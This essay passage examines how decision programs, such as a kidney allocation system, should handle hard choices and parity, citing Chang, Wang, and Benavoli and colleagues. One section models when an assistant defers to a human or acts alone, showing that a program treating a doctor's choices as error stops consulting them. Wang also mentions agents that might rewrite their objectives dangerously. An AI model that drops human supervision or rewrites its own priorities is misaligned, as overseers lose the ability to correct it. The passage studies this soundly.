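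Under the framework, programs would instead use judgements about value. In the kidney program, an infant and a grown son who visits weekly each add one to the "number of dependants". The kind of program Chang wants would start from a judgement about how badly other people need the patient. Laitinen and Sahlgren give independent reasons for wanting such inputs. Differences in value do not follow measurable differences in any simple way, since a tenth car adds less to a person's life than the first, and a machine with one part missing may be worth nothing.

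Somebody still has to supply the judgements, though Chang allows a program to infer them from other evidence, such as what colleagues write about a job candidate, as long as the final comparison uses the judgement and not the evidence. Proxies can still mislead at this earlier stage, just as they can in the final comparison. But a doctor can read "others depend heavily on this patient" and dispute it more easily than a predicted cost.

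Chang also wants a separate small program for each kind of choice, with the kinds divided by which values matter. A good hire for a university department needs different qualities from a good hire for a factory, so one program should not rank both. A hospital, for example, would have one program to allocate kidneys and another to allocate places in a rehabilitation clinic.

The third element is human commitment. In Chang's example, a hiring program finds that two candidates are on a par. Arun is more productive, and Bing is more creative and better in a team. The program sends both to the hiring committee, which can commit the firm to productivity. If it does, the program makes the smallest change to the importance of productivity that puts Arun first, without changing the rankings it has already delivered. The committee can instead *drift*, which means choosing Arun for good reasons without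 committing the firm to productivity. The program then records the choice but continues to treat the pair as a hard case.

In the kidney program, for example, suppose the committee commits to waiting time and so to B. B beats A only when the weight of life-years is below 0.467, so the smallest change is to cut the range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.4–0.466. C still ranks below both. Under the bell-curve assumption above, the share of unranked pairs falls from 14% to about 5%, so one decision about two patients settles nearly two-thirds of the hard choices that the program would otherwise have referred.

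This is why Chang insists that the commitment must be real. If the committee only drifted and the program recorded a commitment, the program would stop referring cases that the committee still finds hard. She also holds that even an accurate prediction of what people would commit to is no substitute, because the act of committing adds new value to an option.

That view is controversial, and it fits some choices better than others. A person who commits to a career can plausibly give themselves new reasons to pursue it. It is less clear that a committee can strengthen B's claim to a kidney by an act of will when A would go without one as a result. The committee can still adopt a policy and say that it has done so, and the kidney program needs only this weaker idea. Chang grants that the design might be useful even if her theory of hard choices is wrong.

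She also accepts that the order in which cases arrive will affect later decisions, because she thinks human values develop this way. That may be harmless for a firm, but two hospitals that started with the same range and saw the same patients in a different order could end up with different rules for who receives an organ, and patients would have reason to complain. A hospital could reduce this problem by collecting hard cases for some months, reviewing them together, and then changing its weights once.

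The mathematics comes from the logician Kit Fine, who proposed representing the approximate difference between two options instead of the value of each. This agrees with the finding that parity can be represented by a range of scores for each pair of patients, but not by a range for each patient. *The Parity Model*, a page by Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes the project as it stands, a small one-year study with simplified "toy" models, funded by a UK government-backed research grant, but gives no test results. One part of the project concerns recruitment, and another is an app that would help people work through hard personal choices.

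### Whether a machine can commit

Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that a machine can't make the commitment itself, though a designer might want it to when people are too slow or too few. A person who makes a promise creates a new reason, because people have a kind of authority over their own conduct. Robots have no such authority, so when a robot does one thing rather than another, this gives nobody a new reason.

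They also deny that designers can commit on the robot's behalf, because a robot programmed always to prefer B to A does not recognise the choice as hard. The designers may have no standing to make the commitment either, just as nobody can make a meeting's decision before the meeting takes place. And a commitment made in advance leads to new hard choices. Suppose A's prospects improve to 13 years after the committee commits to B over A. Within the narrowed range of weights, B still wins at 0.4 but A wins at 0.466, so the program must ask the committee again.

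Much of this supports Chang, who also reserves commitment for people and whose program is supposed to ask again. Laitinen and Sahlgren's argument counts against fully autonomous robots said to resolve hard choices, and their own example of a workable system, a delivery robot that stops and phones its user, has a human in the loop. They separately object that parity would require huge datasets of labelled pairs because it is not transitive. A set of permitted weights avoids much of that labelling because it implies a verdict on every pair, including unlabelled ones.

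Wang reaches a similar conclusion about machines by different reasoning. Wang defines resolving a hard choice as coming to prefer one option through deliberation, which involves changing one's own objectives. Some systems can already adjust their rewards, but only within learning procedures that people designed for their own purposes. Wang does not think we should necessarily want systems with more freedom to change their objectives. An agent that could rewrite its priorities might adopt dangerous ones, would be harder to interpret, and might make trade-offs that people ought to make. But if we ever want to hold such agents accountable for hard choices, Wang thinks they would have to resolve those choices rather than merely pick an option.

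Wang also criticises Chang, arguing that the difference between people and machines proves little by itself, because ordinary computer programs have made choices for people for decades without recognising hard ones, and few people thought this a defect. Wang instead points to three harms. First, if ethicists all agree that several sets of weights are permissible, no single set can match their view. Second, people may distrust a decision maker that never treats a choice as hard. Third, as with the forced surveys, a program that learns from choices cannot distinguish a real preference from an arbitrary pick. The last seems the most serious for the kidney program, because it affects the weights the program uses for everybody.

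### Assistants that are unsure what people want

Benavoli and colleagues argue formally that assistants should allow for incomplete preferences. Their model is a game between one person and one robot. The robot's only objective is to do what is best for the person by the person's own standards, which it has to learn from the person's choices. It has found an action that may improve on the current plan. It can act at once, do nothing, or defer, in which case the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

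Suppose the current plan is to treat B and the program proposes treating A instead. The program assigns a 50% probability to A being better by 0.2, according to the doctor's values, and a 50% probability to A being worse by 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 on average. Deferring to a doctor who never makes mistakes is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, because the doctor approves A only when it is better. If the doctor makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time, deferring is worth 0.0625, still more than acting at once. Deferring and acting at once are worth the same when the doctor is wrong a third of the time.

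Now suppose the program is certain that A is better by 0.2. Acting is worth 0.2 and deferring to a doctor who errs a quarter of the time is worth 0.15, so the program has no reason to defer. The general results follow the same pattern.

| | Program certain of the person's values | Program uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always best |
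| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Deferring is best if the program is uncertain enough |

In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a program that kept only its best estimate of the person's values never deferred. Programs that also tracked the uncertainty in that estimate sometimes deferred. In the kidney example, if the penalty for consulting even a perfect doctor exceeds 0.05, the program does better by acting alone. A hospital that wants to keep its supervisory role should therefore avoid penalising the program for each question.

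A person's preferences are incomplete when they cannot compare some of the options. A doctor who cannot compare A and B but is forced to choose may choose A on one day and B on another. A program that assumes a single scale of value treats this variation as error. If it estimates that the doctor is wrong half the time, deferring in the example is worth only 0.025, so the program stops consulting the doctor and acts on its own, even though neither answer was a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the program must let people say that two options are incomparable, and must represent their values on several scales.

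The argument is sound within the model, but it does not establish the broader claim that safe assistants *require* incomplete preferences. The results in the table assume that the person has complete preferences, so the program stays under supervision there because it is uncertain. Incompleteness is needed only to describe a person whose preferences have gaps. The model also assumes that the program has no aims of its own, knows how the person's errors arise, and can always find the best action to propose. It includes only one person, whereas doctors, patients and committee members may disagree. A program that keeps learning also becomes more certain, so it has less reason to defer to a fallible doctor over time.

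### The case for a complete ranking

Giving the program one set of weights and accepting the result has considerable advantages. The same patients always produce the same decision. An auditor can repeat the calculation, and a patient can learn exactly why someone else came first. The program needs no record of past offers, and nobody has to be woken at night to make a decision. When doctors settle the hard cases, prejudice can go unnoticed because each choice is permissible on its own.

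People can use a complete ranking and still confront hard choices. In the liver study, each policy ranks patients automatically once somebody has set its parameters, so people face the hard choice once, when they choose between policies. The kidney committee could likewise make its hard choice once, by choosing a weight of 0.5 in a public meeting and publishing its reasons. Every decision would then be consistent with the comparisons that hold across the whole range of weights.

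However, the precision is partly an illusion. At a weight of 0.5, A leads B by 0.05, equivalent to 0.6 years of life. If the doctors have overestimated A's gain by eight months, B should have ranked first. The program always gives the same answer for the same figures, but another doctor might have entered different ones. Laitinen and Sahlgren warn that a very precise calculation can be an error when the truth about the options is not precise.

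The other responses can also be audited. The hospital can publish the permitted range of weights and log every case in which those weights disagreed. It can draw lots by a method that an auditor can rerun. For referred cases, it can check whether doctors favour one group of patients over time. If 200 hard choices each involved one patient from the north of the city and one from the south, and the north won 150 of them, the hospital should investigate why. A program with a single weight of 0.5 might favour the north just as heavily, but there would be no record that those 200 cases could have gone either way.

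It therefore seems sensible for the program to use both the official weight, to produce a definite answer, and the full range of weights, to flag cases where that answer depends on the weight chosen. A doctor reviews the flagged cases before surgery if there is time. Otherwise, the program follows the official weight, and the committee reviews those cases afterwards.
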